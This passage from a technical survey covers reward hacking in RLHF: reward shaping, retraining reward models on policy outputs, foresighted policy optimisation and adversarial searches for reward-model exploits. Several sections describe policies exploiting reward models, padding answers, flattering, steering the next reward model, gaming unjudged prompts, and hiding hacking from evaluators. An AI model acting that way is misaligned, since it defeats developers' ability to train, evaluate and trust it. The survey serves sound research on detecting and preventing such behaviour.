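$$r(x,y) = B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(u(x,y) - m(x))\big).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how sharply the reward rises around the threshold. As $\alpha$ grows, the average utility approaches the optimum, but a moderate value can lose much of the gain. In the political example, the average utility is 1.30 at $\alpha = 2$ and 1.66 at $\alpha = 10$.

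### How does the bound limit hacking?

With a reward bound of $B = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, training can't make any response more than about 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability by at most $e^3$ and divides by the sum $Z(x)$, which is at least 1 because no reward is below zero. A hack with a reference probability of one in a million could therefore reach at most about 20 in a million, however highly the reward model scored it. Without a bound, the same hack could receive most of the probability if its score were high enough.

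This protects well against rare hacks but not common ones. A hack that made up 10% of the reference policy's answers could reach 69%, as the neutral answer did.

The 20-fold limit applies when the policy gets one reward for a whole response. If the reward steers each token separately, the limit applies at every token, so the total effect can grow with length. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is then at most $TB/\beta$ for a response of $T$ tokens. For 128 tokens, this bound is 384 nats, compared with 3 nats for a reward on the whole response. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, policies that had moved less than 384 nats still exploited their reward models, so the token-level guarantee is weak.

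### What did the experiments find?

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested their method with two existing techniques for inference-time alignment, which adjusts a model's choice of each token without changing its weights. ARGS uses the reward model to score the unfinished text with each candidate token added. Controlled decoding trains a small network to predict the final reward from the text so far.

The reference policies were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from HH-RLHF (a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants) and SHP (a collection of Reddit posts). Public Skywork reward models supplied the utilities.

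The main baselines were unshaped rewards and two simple ways of rescaling them. Min-max scaling maps the sampled rewards onto a fixed range, and mean-std scaling subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows the average reward of 1,000 responses.

| Model, prompts and technique | Reference policy | Unshaped | Better of the two rescalings | Smooth threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
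| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

The threshold method came first every time, though sometimes by a small margin. The table leaves out controlled decoding with Llama, which didn't improve on the reference policy even with unshaped rewards.

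The same reward model guided the responses and scored them, so these figures can't rule out reward hacking. As a check, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. On average, the threshold method won or tied in 66.8% of comparisons against unshaped rewards, 69.6% against min-max scaling and 66.7% against mean-std scaling.

These win-tie rates may overstate the method's strength, because two identical methods would always tie and so score 100%. Against unshaped rewards, the threshold method lost 33.2% of the time. If more than about a third of the comparisons were ties, it won less often than it lost.

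The experiments don't test the theorem's threshold very directly either. Wang, Lin and colleagues capped the weight $\exp(B/\beta)$ at 2 to keep the calculation stable. The same cap would lower the threshold in the political example from 1.69 to 1.18. They also reduced the bound for prompts whose sampled rewards were close together.

The position of the threshold still seems to matter. On the SHP prompts with Qwen, the paper's method gave an average reward of 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with controlled decoding. Setting the threshold at the plain average of the sampled rewards gave 3.30 and 3.18, and a simple cap on the rewards gave 3.29 and 2.96.

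In a separate appendix test, Wang, Lin and colleagues looked for reward hacking directly, using ARGS with Qwen on HH-RLHF. As they raised the reward strength, $1/\beta$, from 0.5 to 2, the unbounded score increased, but the win-tie rate against the reference policy, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 5 reduced this problem, and a cap of 2 prevented it. But this test used simple caps instead of the threshold method, and the main experiments used a reward strength just below the point where hacking or incoherent text appeared, so neither shows whether the threshold method would resist hacking under stronger optimisation.

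### What if the reward model is wrong?

The leader in this game knows the user's true utility for every response. In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues use the learned reward model's scores as that utility, so the method corrects the reference policy's bias but not the reward model's errors.

It can even make those errors more damaging. The earlier padding example has the same numbers as the political one, with the padded answer in place of the neutral one. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy gives the padded answer 23% of the time when trained on the reward model's own scores and 69% of the time when trained on the threshold reward.

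Frankel and Kartik gave nearly the opposite advice, to put less weight on data that people can manipulate. This helps when optimisation makes the scores less informative, but if the scores are right and the reference policy keeps the trained policy from following them, a stronger reward helps.

In one robustness check, adding independent random noise to the scores hardly changed the results, but a reward model's most damaging errors tend to be systematic, such as scoring longer responses higher. A more relevant check used one reward model to guide the responses and another to score them. The threshold method still came first in all three combinations, but its gain over unshaped rewards was only 0.06 for one pair of reward models, which ranked the same response best out of ten for just 20% of prompts.

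### Bounded rewards during training

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the best evidence comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They recommend that a reward have an upper and lower limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, called Preference as Reward, uses

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

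where $r$ is the reward model's score for the policy's response and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its score for a response from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the policy's response. By default, the method averages this probability over ten reference responses, though one worked about as well.

The formula is a special case of the smooth threshold reward, with $B$ and $\alpha$ both equal to 1 and the reference response's score as the threshold. Unlike the optimal threshold, this one can be set without predicting how the policy will respond.

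| Lead over the reference response | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

A policy that scores the same as the reference policy has a strong incentive to improve, but increasing its lead from 5 to 10 points adds almost nothing to its reward. This is useful because very high scores are often unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted preference followed a separate judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, a lead of roughly 1.4 points, and became less reliable above that.

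The shaped reward's levelling off restrains the policy more than its upper limit does. The main experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.005, so a reward of 1 could in theory multiply a response's odds by $e^{200}$, and the limit doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy here. But because the reward levels off, raising a response's lead from 5 to 10 multiplies its odds by less than 4, compared with $e^{1000}$ under the raw score.

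They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained policy's responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests. The win rates are corrected for response length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% |
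| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling is tied to a running average that rises with the policy's scores. In a second pass through the data, win rates fell for min-max scaling and the averaged reward model but stayed high for Preference as Reward.

Some of the benefit may come from more stable training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make that harder. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance of the critic's target, but with their discount factor of 0.999 that limit is a million, so the proof explains little about these runs. The critic loss they measured was smaller and steadier with the shaped reward, which is better evidence.

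Shaping the reward helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the unshaped reward, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as its score rose. With the shaped reward, it finished at about 62%. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the unshaped reward gave a slightly better final result.

Another possible reason is that GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation, which stretches small differences near the ceiling back to full size. The division also means that multiplying every reward by a constant has almost no effect. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest using their method with GRPO, but the size of the bound $B$ would then hardly matter unless the developer removed the division.

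Fu and colleagues say that shaping did little to raise the best win rate a policy reached during training. It mainly helped by keeping the policy near its best for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. Direct preference optimization did as well or better in several of their comparisons.

### Two-level problems without an exact solution

The threshold is easy to compute because the KL penalty gives an exact formula for the policy's response. Earlier work on two-level problems allowed for settings without such a formula, such as a robot whose actions change what it faces next. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) puts the reward model's parameters $\nu$ at the upper level and the policy's parameters $\theta$ at the lower level. To improve $\nu$, the designer needs to know how the best policy $\theta^*(\nu)$ would change if the reward changed slightly.

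At the best policy, the derivative of the policy's objective $V$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\nu$ gives, for a single parameter of each kind,

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\nu} = -\frac{\partial^2 V/\partial\nu\,\partial\theta}{\partial^2 V/\partial\theta^2}.$$

Suppose the reward adds $\nu$ per unit of length $\theta$, and $V = \nu\theta - 2\theta^2$. The formula gives $-1/(-4) = 1/4$, so raising $\nu$ by 1 lengthens the best response by a quarter of a unit.

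A real policy has many parameters, so the denominator becomes the Hessian, a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. The method needs the inverse of this matrix, which for a policy with eight billion parameters would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated robots that walked, opened doors and pressed buttons. Simulated teachers compared the robots' behaviour, and the algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods to learn a task.

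Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid the Hessian by turning the two-level problem into a single-level one. Their algorithm adjusts the reward and the policy together, and subtracts a penalty from the leader's payoff. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the gap between the highest value any policy could get under the current reward and the value the current policy gets.

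If $\lambda$ is too small, the solution includes a policy that the reward wouldn't produce. In the political example, $\lambda = 1$ gives a policy that chooses the neutral answer 86% of the time, but the true best response to rewards of 0 and 3 chooses it only 69% of the time. With $\lambda = 100$, the solution's policy chooses it 69.3% of the time. However, a larger $\lambda$ means more training steps in Shen and colleagues' analysis.

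This approach needs only first derivatives, so each calculation takes much less compute. However, every update to the reward still requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward to measure the gap. For a language model, that could mean a full reinforcement learning run before each small change to the reward model.

The leaders in these problems can also have different aims. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' problem, the leader maximises the user's utility. When Chakraborty and colleagues apply their framework to human feedback, the leader instead tries to predict people's preferences between examples of the policy's own behaviour. This aim differs slightly from making the policy behave well. If everything the policy did were equally good, the result of each comparison would be random, and no reward model could predict it better than chance. But the objective does account for how changing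 the reward changes the policy, and therefore the data on which the reward model has to be accurate.

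## What happens when the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs?

A developer can correct the reward model after seeing how the policy responds to it, instead of predicting the response. In iterated RLHF, people compare outputs from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices and runs another round of reinforcement learning. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe this as widespread practice in industry and ask whether it removes overoptimisation, only postpones it or keeps producing it in new forms.

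### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the bank has two groups of borrowers. If it forecast a 50% chance of default for both, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. A group's default rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point its forecast is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below. This is a version of a coin-flip example in the paper. The table shows the riskier group, and the safer group mirrors it.

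| Forecast | Defaults that follow | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (fits the old data) | 75% | 0.190 |
| 75% (after retraining once) | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| 76.7% (retraining no longer changes it) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The 76.7% forecast is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. The 90% forecast is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest error once borrowers have responded. It is ten points too high, but it drives the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual defaults easier to predict. It also pushes more of the riskier group into default, so a model can be optimal in this sense and still do harm.

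If $D(\phi)$ is the data that result from using a model with parameters $\phi$, and $\ell$ is the loss, the two definitions are

$$\phi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big], \qquad \phi_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

In strategic classification, the optimal model is the Stackelberg solution. In Frankel and Kartik's analysis, the designer reached a stable weight of 0.68 by refitting, but the optimal weight was 0.59.

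### When does retraining settle down?

In the loan example, each round of retraining closes three quarters of the remaining gap to the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

$$\rho = \frac{L\,b}{a} < 1.$$

Here $L$ is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, $b$ is how sharply the slope of the loss changes when the data move, and $a$ is how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\rho$, so with $\rho = 0.5$, ten rounds shrink it by a factor of at least 1,000.

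Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose enough drivers stay home to prevent a traffic jam when the forecast chance of one is at least 50%, but a jam occurs when the forecast is lower. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0% and 100%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier convergence results assume that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data.

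*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can also converge to the worst possible model. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\phi$, between −1 and 1, and a loss of $\phi^2/2 - \phi z$, and the data respond to the model so that $z = 0.75\phi$. For fixed data the best $\phi$ is $z$, so each round of retraining multiplies $\phi$ by 0.75, and $\phi$ converges to zero. But once the data have responded, the loss is $-\phi^2/4$, which is highest at zero.

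*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when $\rho$ is above 1, even a cleverer procedure than plain retraining is unlikely to find a stable model quickly in general. Just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast algorithm is known. For a required precision of 0.001, hard cases exist with $\rho$ no higher than about 1.07, even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. Any method that relies on retraining runs needs exponentially many in the worst case.

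Searching for the optimal model can also be hard. Hardt and colleagues showed that computing the best rule can be NP-hard, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that even finding a rule that can't be improved by changing a single decision can be hard. The hard cases in both results are contrived, and a typical problem may be much easier.

### What would a stable reward model look like?

A reward model fits this framework if we treat the trained policy's responses as the data produced by using the reward model. The convergence theorem doesn't apply directly, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, but it suggests that retraining is less likely to converge when the KL penalty is weak. Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy's responses change more after a small change in the scores, which increases $L$.

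Retraining a reward model changes the mix of responses that people compare, but it doesn't normally change which of two given responses they prefer. A reward model that scored every response correctly would therefore be stable under any policy. In this respect, reward models are easier to deal with than loan forecasts, which can change whether a borrower defaults.

Inaccurate reward models can also be stable. Suppose a reward model scores "I don't know" three points too low relative to a guess that is equally common under the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal training reduces the odds of "I don't know" to about one in ten trillion. The policy will almost never produce that answer for anyone to compare with another, so retraining on the policy's responses can't correct its score. Bechavod and colleagues had the same problem with features that nobody had a reason to change.

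### Who leads when both sides keep learning?

In the original game, the designer leads because it publishes a rule and applicants respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that who leads depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past that filter. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, their new emails will mostly face a filter that has already adapted to them. Spammers who plan for this adaptation are leaders, even without announcing a strategy.

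"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" proves that a designer who updates much more slowly than the agents ends up at the equilibrium where the designer moves first and the agents respond, while one who updates much faster ends up at the equilibrium where the agents move first. The proof assumes that the agents learn well from experience and that the difference in speed is large enough.

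The designer can do better as the follower. Zrnic and colleagues show that with logistic regression and fixed true labels, both sides prefer the agents to lead. Frankel and Kartik's model helps explain how this could happen. If the designer always refits at once, the average estimate equals the average true value, however much people inflate their data. People who chose their behaviour as a group would therefore gain nothing from the effort of inflating their data, and would stop. The designer could then trust the data fully, and its error would fall from 0.29 to zero.

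Applicants have difficulty acting as a group. One applicant has too little influence to change the next classifier, so each person still benefits from gaming the current one. Ride-sharing drivers have sometimes managed to coordinate, by logging off together to trigger higher prices and then coming back. A policy doesn't need to coordinate with others, because it produces all the responses the developer uses to retrain the reward model, or one response in each pair.

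In most iterated RLHF, however, the reward model is still the leader. Wolf and colleagues, for example, trained each policy for 6,000 steps before changing the reward model. Even retraining the reward model every few steps wouldn't automatically make the policy an effective leader, because ordinary reinforcement learning scores each response with the current reward model and ignores the next one.

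*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the leader a policy that faces another policy instead of a reward model. The leader answers a prompt, and the second policy sees that answer and tries to give a better one. This removes the reward model's single score, which can't represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

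### The part of the gradient that training leaves out

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) works out what a policy would do if its training accounted for the reward model's reaction. It makes the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, reversing Shen and colleagues' order. Gauthier and colleagues take this order from STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024), which solves the game by nested gradient updates. They add a formula for how the policy's influence on the reward model affects the policy's best strategy.

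Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model that results from retraining on that policy's responses, and $J$ the usual objective of average reward minus the KL penalty. The leader's total payoff is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

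Algorithms such as PPO use only the standard term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term measures how a change in the policy affects the policy's score by altering the next reward model.

Suppose an answer of $y$ hundred words has a usefulness of $4y - y^2$, which peaks at 200 words. The reward model can only give a fixed number of points, $\phi$, per hundred words, so its score is $\phi y$. A term of $0.1y^2$, subtracted from the score, represents the KL penalty. If the policy always writes answers of length $y$ and the developer retrains the reward model on accurate judgments of their usefulness, the new rate is $\phi = 4 - y$.

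At 200 words, the rate is 2. The standard term is $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$, so ordinary training makes the answers longer. But each extra hundred words lowers the next rate by 1, which subtracts 2 points at this length. The steering term is therefore −2 and the total gradient is −0.4, so following it makes the answers slightly shorter.

If the developer retrains the reward model after every small policy step, ordinary training ends at 333 words, while training with both terms ends at 182.

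| Who judges usefulness | Ordinary training | With the steering term |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judges | 333 words, usefulness 2.2 | 182 words, usefulness 4.0 |
| Judges who overrate length by 2 points per hundred words | 500 words, usefulness −5.0 | 273 words, usefulness 3.5 |

The reward model in the first row correctly scores the answers it was just trained on, but it can't represent that longer answers would be worse, so its score always seems to favour a bit more length. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of ordinary training to reach the leader's solution.

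One source describes retraining as a loop in which the policy exploits an error and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces it. The same source's more detailed account is less severe. In that account, retraining may well correct the exploited error, but by then the policy has moved on to responses where the reward model is again unreliable.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the steering term as a bonus for each response. The bonus is large if adding the response to the reward model's training data would shift the model's parameters in a direction that raises the policy's average score. A policy that follows the full gradient therefore behaves as if its reward were the reward model's score plus this bonus. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the bonus to ordinary training, with a weight the developer chooses.

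The exact bonus requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that made PARL impractical for large models. They replace it with two simpler versions:

- The relaxed correction looks only at how training on a response would change the score of that same response. With a squared-error loss, it is $-(r - U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$, where $r$ is the score and $U$ is the true utility. It penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones.
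- The lookahead correction doesn't need the true utility. It compares the scores from the last two versions of the reward model, and treats a fall as a sign that the response is overrated. For trained preference pairs, the comparison uses the lead over a reference response.

The relaxed correction assumes that developers know $U$ for every response, which they usually don't. If they did, they could train the policy on $U$ directly. Results with this correction show what happens if the reward model's error is known, so testing whether a developer could use the method requires the lookahead version.

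In one toy experiment, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and true utility had a single narrow peak with a value of 10. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away under ordinary training, but converged on it with the relaxed correction. In another experiment, a linear reward model scored points in 50 dimensions, of which only three mattered. Under ordinary training, the policy increasingly exploited the other 47.

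A simpler remedy, widening both layers of the reward model to 256 units, largely removed the collapse without any foresight. Keeping all earlier samples also let ordinary training approach the peak, but enlarging the memory from 50 to 500 samples did not reliably help. In these experiments, alignment collapse thus depended on a reward model that was too simple or was retrained on too few earlier samples.

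The language model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ran for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses, and the training procedure selected the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. The policy then trained on the selected response, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and a reference response. Afterwards, another language model compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

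| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Relaxed correction against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The lookahead advantage is small. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test, or about 0.057 in a two-sided test, and each method was trained only once. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed near 49% for all three policies, so neither correction damaged general ability.

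Another problem is that the stand-in for human judgment was a frozen copy of the starting model, which assigned higher utility to responses whose words were more probable under that model. The relaxed correction may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The same objection applies to the lookahead correction's smaller gain, because that correction estimates the same error, and its estimate had the same sign as the frozen model's 93% of the time.

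### When does foresight exploit errors instead?

The steering term rewards any response that moves the reward model in the policy's favour. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this includes a bonus for responses that push the reward model to overrate them. Yet they also describe a foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting. For a squared-error loss, the exact bonus for a response $y$ is

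$$\big(U(y) - r(y)\big)\,k(y),$$

where $k(y)$ measures whether raising the score of $y$ would also raise the average score of the policy's responses. If $k$ is positive, overrated responses get a penalty, and foresight corrects the error. If $k$ is negative, they get a bonus.

The bonus always has the right sign if the reward model is a weighted sum of features plus a free constant, and the developer refits it by least squares to accurate judgments of the policy's own responses. This fit makes the average score equal the average true utility, so the policy can't raise one without raising the other. $k$ is then exactly 1 for every response, and the bonus is $U - r$. Adding it to the score $r$ gives the true utility, even if the features are too crude to describe quality properly.

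Foresight corrects the policy only when the judgments are right. In the second row of the length table, a mild example of wrong judgments, the foresighted policy writes 273 words because the judges like long answers. It still does far better than ordinary training because it avoids the reward model's additional errors. But its objective is now the judges' opinion, so if it could learn to persuade them of false claims, foresight would give it a reason to do so.

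A foresighted policy could also exploit accurate judgments if people saw only some of its responses. Suppose that on the prompts people judge, the policy writes good answers, worth 2, in 200 words and poor answers, worth 0, in 100 words. A reward model that uses only length will learn to add 2 points per hundred words. On prompts that nobody judges, the policy can then write poor answers of 300 words and receive a score of 4. The reward model learns this misleading rule from correct judgments because the policy padded only its good answers on the judged prompts.

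This trick works only if the policy can distinguish prompts whose responses people will judge from those used for reinforcement learning. Developers often use different prompts for the two purposes, as Wolf and colleagues did. If the developer draws both sets at random from the same source, the policy can't distinguish them, and the responses people judge are a representative sample of those the reward model scores.

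The relaxed correction can't reward such tricks, because it includes only a response's effect on its own score, for which $k$ is always positive. The lookahead correction is meant to have the same sign, but the sign is only estimated. So the experiments tested a penalty for overrated responses, and they are not evidence that a policy with real foresight would correct its reward model's errors.

### What does retraining fix?

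Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of iterated RLHF. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in place of human judges. The developers' reward models were much smaller, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

After the first round, the true reward fell sharply once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and became negative. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at large distances, provided each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between the learned score and the true reward narrowed with each round.

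The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, 4,000 by the end. Some of that benefit comes from having more data, but reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first reward model. So it also mattered that the comparisons came from policies that were already exploiting a reward model. Without the older comparisons, a retrained reward model can again give high scores to exploits that earlier retraining had corrected. The advantage of keeping old data agrees with Gauthier and colleagues' toy experiment.

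The results also depended on where each policy started. Some runs continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, which keeps the training already done. These policies couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous policy's starting point and its final state gave steady improvement, but the results never matched those from restarting. A better reward model evidently doesn't correct an overoptimised policy on its own, partly because after long training the policy's responses vary too little for it to find better ones.

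When the reward models were small, averaging the scores or parameters of models from different rounds did no better than using the latest model. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched retraining on all the data.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. In each round, the distribution of learned scores again diverged from that of true rewards once the policy had moved far enough. Retraining therefore made the reward model reliable over a wider range, but still a limited one. These results come from small models and simulated judges with fixed opinions, so the number of rounds a large model would need is unknown.

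### Finding the exploits first

A developer can also search for a reward model's errors before training the real policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy for this purpose, in a method called Adv-RM. It works as follows:

1. An adversarial policy learns to write responses that the target reward model scores above an ordinary response, but that a second reward model scores as low as possible.
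2. A filter keeps responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Each one becomes the rejected half of a new pair, with a good ordinary response as the preferred half.
4. The developer adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrains the reward model from scratch and repeats the search.

The method assumes that the adversarial response is worse, so no person has to label the new pairs. To test this assumption, the researchers attacked three leading public reward models and asked people and language models to judge the results. They counted an attack as successful if the judge preferred the ordinary response.

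| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The errors were surprisingly crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model mostly didn't work on others. This is encouraging for rewards that combine several checks, because they work best when fooling each check requires a different trick.

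After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks on the retrained reward model. Policies trained against it kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional reward model. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was longer training without going wrong. The new reward model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, barely above the old one's 83.3%.

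Adv-RM replaces labelling with computation. A conventional run with eight-billion-parameter models took 224 hours of A100 GPU time, and two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672. Using well over 1,000 adversarial pairs lowered the final policy's performance, probably because the attacks were too similar to each other.

Adv-RM resembles Levanon and Rosenfeld's training method, which also adds the predicted response to the data before anyone uses the classifier. But the adversarial policy is trained to find outputs on which two reward models disagree, while a real policy is trained only to get a high score. If both reward models overrate confident guesses, the adversarial policy will miss them and the real policy may still learn to guess.

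In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a policy, the Hacker, to find responses that a frozen reward model overrates. An Auditor learns to recognise these responses from the reward model's internal representations. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more flattering, although it wasn't rewarded for flattery. An Auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, so a developer may not need to find every exploit separately.

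Some methods correct the reward while the policy is still training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads the policy's recent responses, especially those that training is reinforcing, and describes any new reward hacking. A judge then checks later responses for the described behaviour and lowers their reward. The penalties can change many times within one run, so the designer reacts much faster than one who retrains the reward model between rounds. This faster reaction moves the policy closer to the position of leader, by Zrnic and colleagues' argument.

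Fast correction can also teach a policy to hide its reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other until they settle on a form of reward hacking that the evaluator no longer detects. Such a pair would be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, since retraining on the evaluator's own verdicts would change nothing. The survey also cites evidence that models which generate all their own reward signals often fail to become reliable judges, and concludes that they still need preference data from people.

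## Does hiding or randomising the reward model help?

Retraining corrects a reward model after a policy has exploited it. A designer might prefer to keep agents from learning the rule, by hiding it or randomising part of the decision. But the standard theory assumes that agents know the rule before they respond to it.

### Why secrecy leaks

Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because a rule can leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. They concede that some problems may need secrecy. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that a secret rule favours insiders who know how the system works.

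The German credit agency SCHUFA keeps its scoring formula secret, so volunteers collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to motivate a model in which people respond to their best guess at a hidden rule.

### The price of opacity

The firm in their model trains a classifier $f$ to withstand gaming by fully informed people, and then keeps it secret. Each applicant sees the features of some other people and the decisions they received, and uses these examples to form an estimate $\hat f$. The price of opacity is

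$$\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f),$$

where $\mathrm{err}(f,g)$ is the share of people that $f$ misclassifies when they respond to $g$. If the price is positive, the firm would have made fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

In the exam example, the school's best cut-off is 79 and the true requirement is 60. Suppose the school hides the cut-off and applicants guess it.

| Cut-off applicants believe in | Qualified people rejected | Price of opacity |
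|---|---|---|
| 79 (correct) | none | 0 |
| 83 | those at 60 to 63 | 4% |
| 75 | those at 60 to 78 | 19% |

Applicants who believe the cutoff is 75 buy just enough coaching to reach 75, and the school rejects them. Their belief is wrong about only four scores, 75 to 78, but many applicants move into that range. If applicants instead guess too high and believe the cutoff is 83, most still get in, and only those who think 83 is out of reach lose their places.

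Everyone whose result changes in this way would have been accepted under a published rule. Some of them may be unqualified, so secrecy can correct some mistakes, but no more than the published rule makes. Ghalme and colleagues therefore prove that secrecy increases the error rate whenever the affected share of people is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

In a simulation with a single normally distributed feature, hiding the rule raised the classifier's error by about 50 percentage points when applicants saw very few examples. The increase levelled off near 30 points at about 100 examples, even though applicants' estimates of the rule were almost perfect by then. With 20,222 real loan requests and simulated responses, the increase fell from about 9 points to 4 as the number of examples rose to 4,096.

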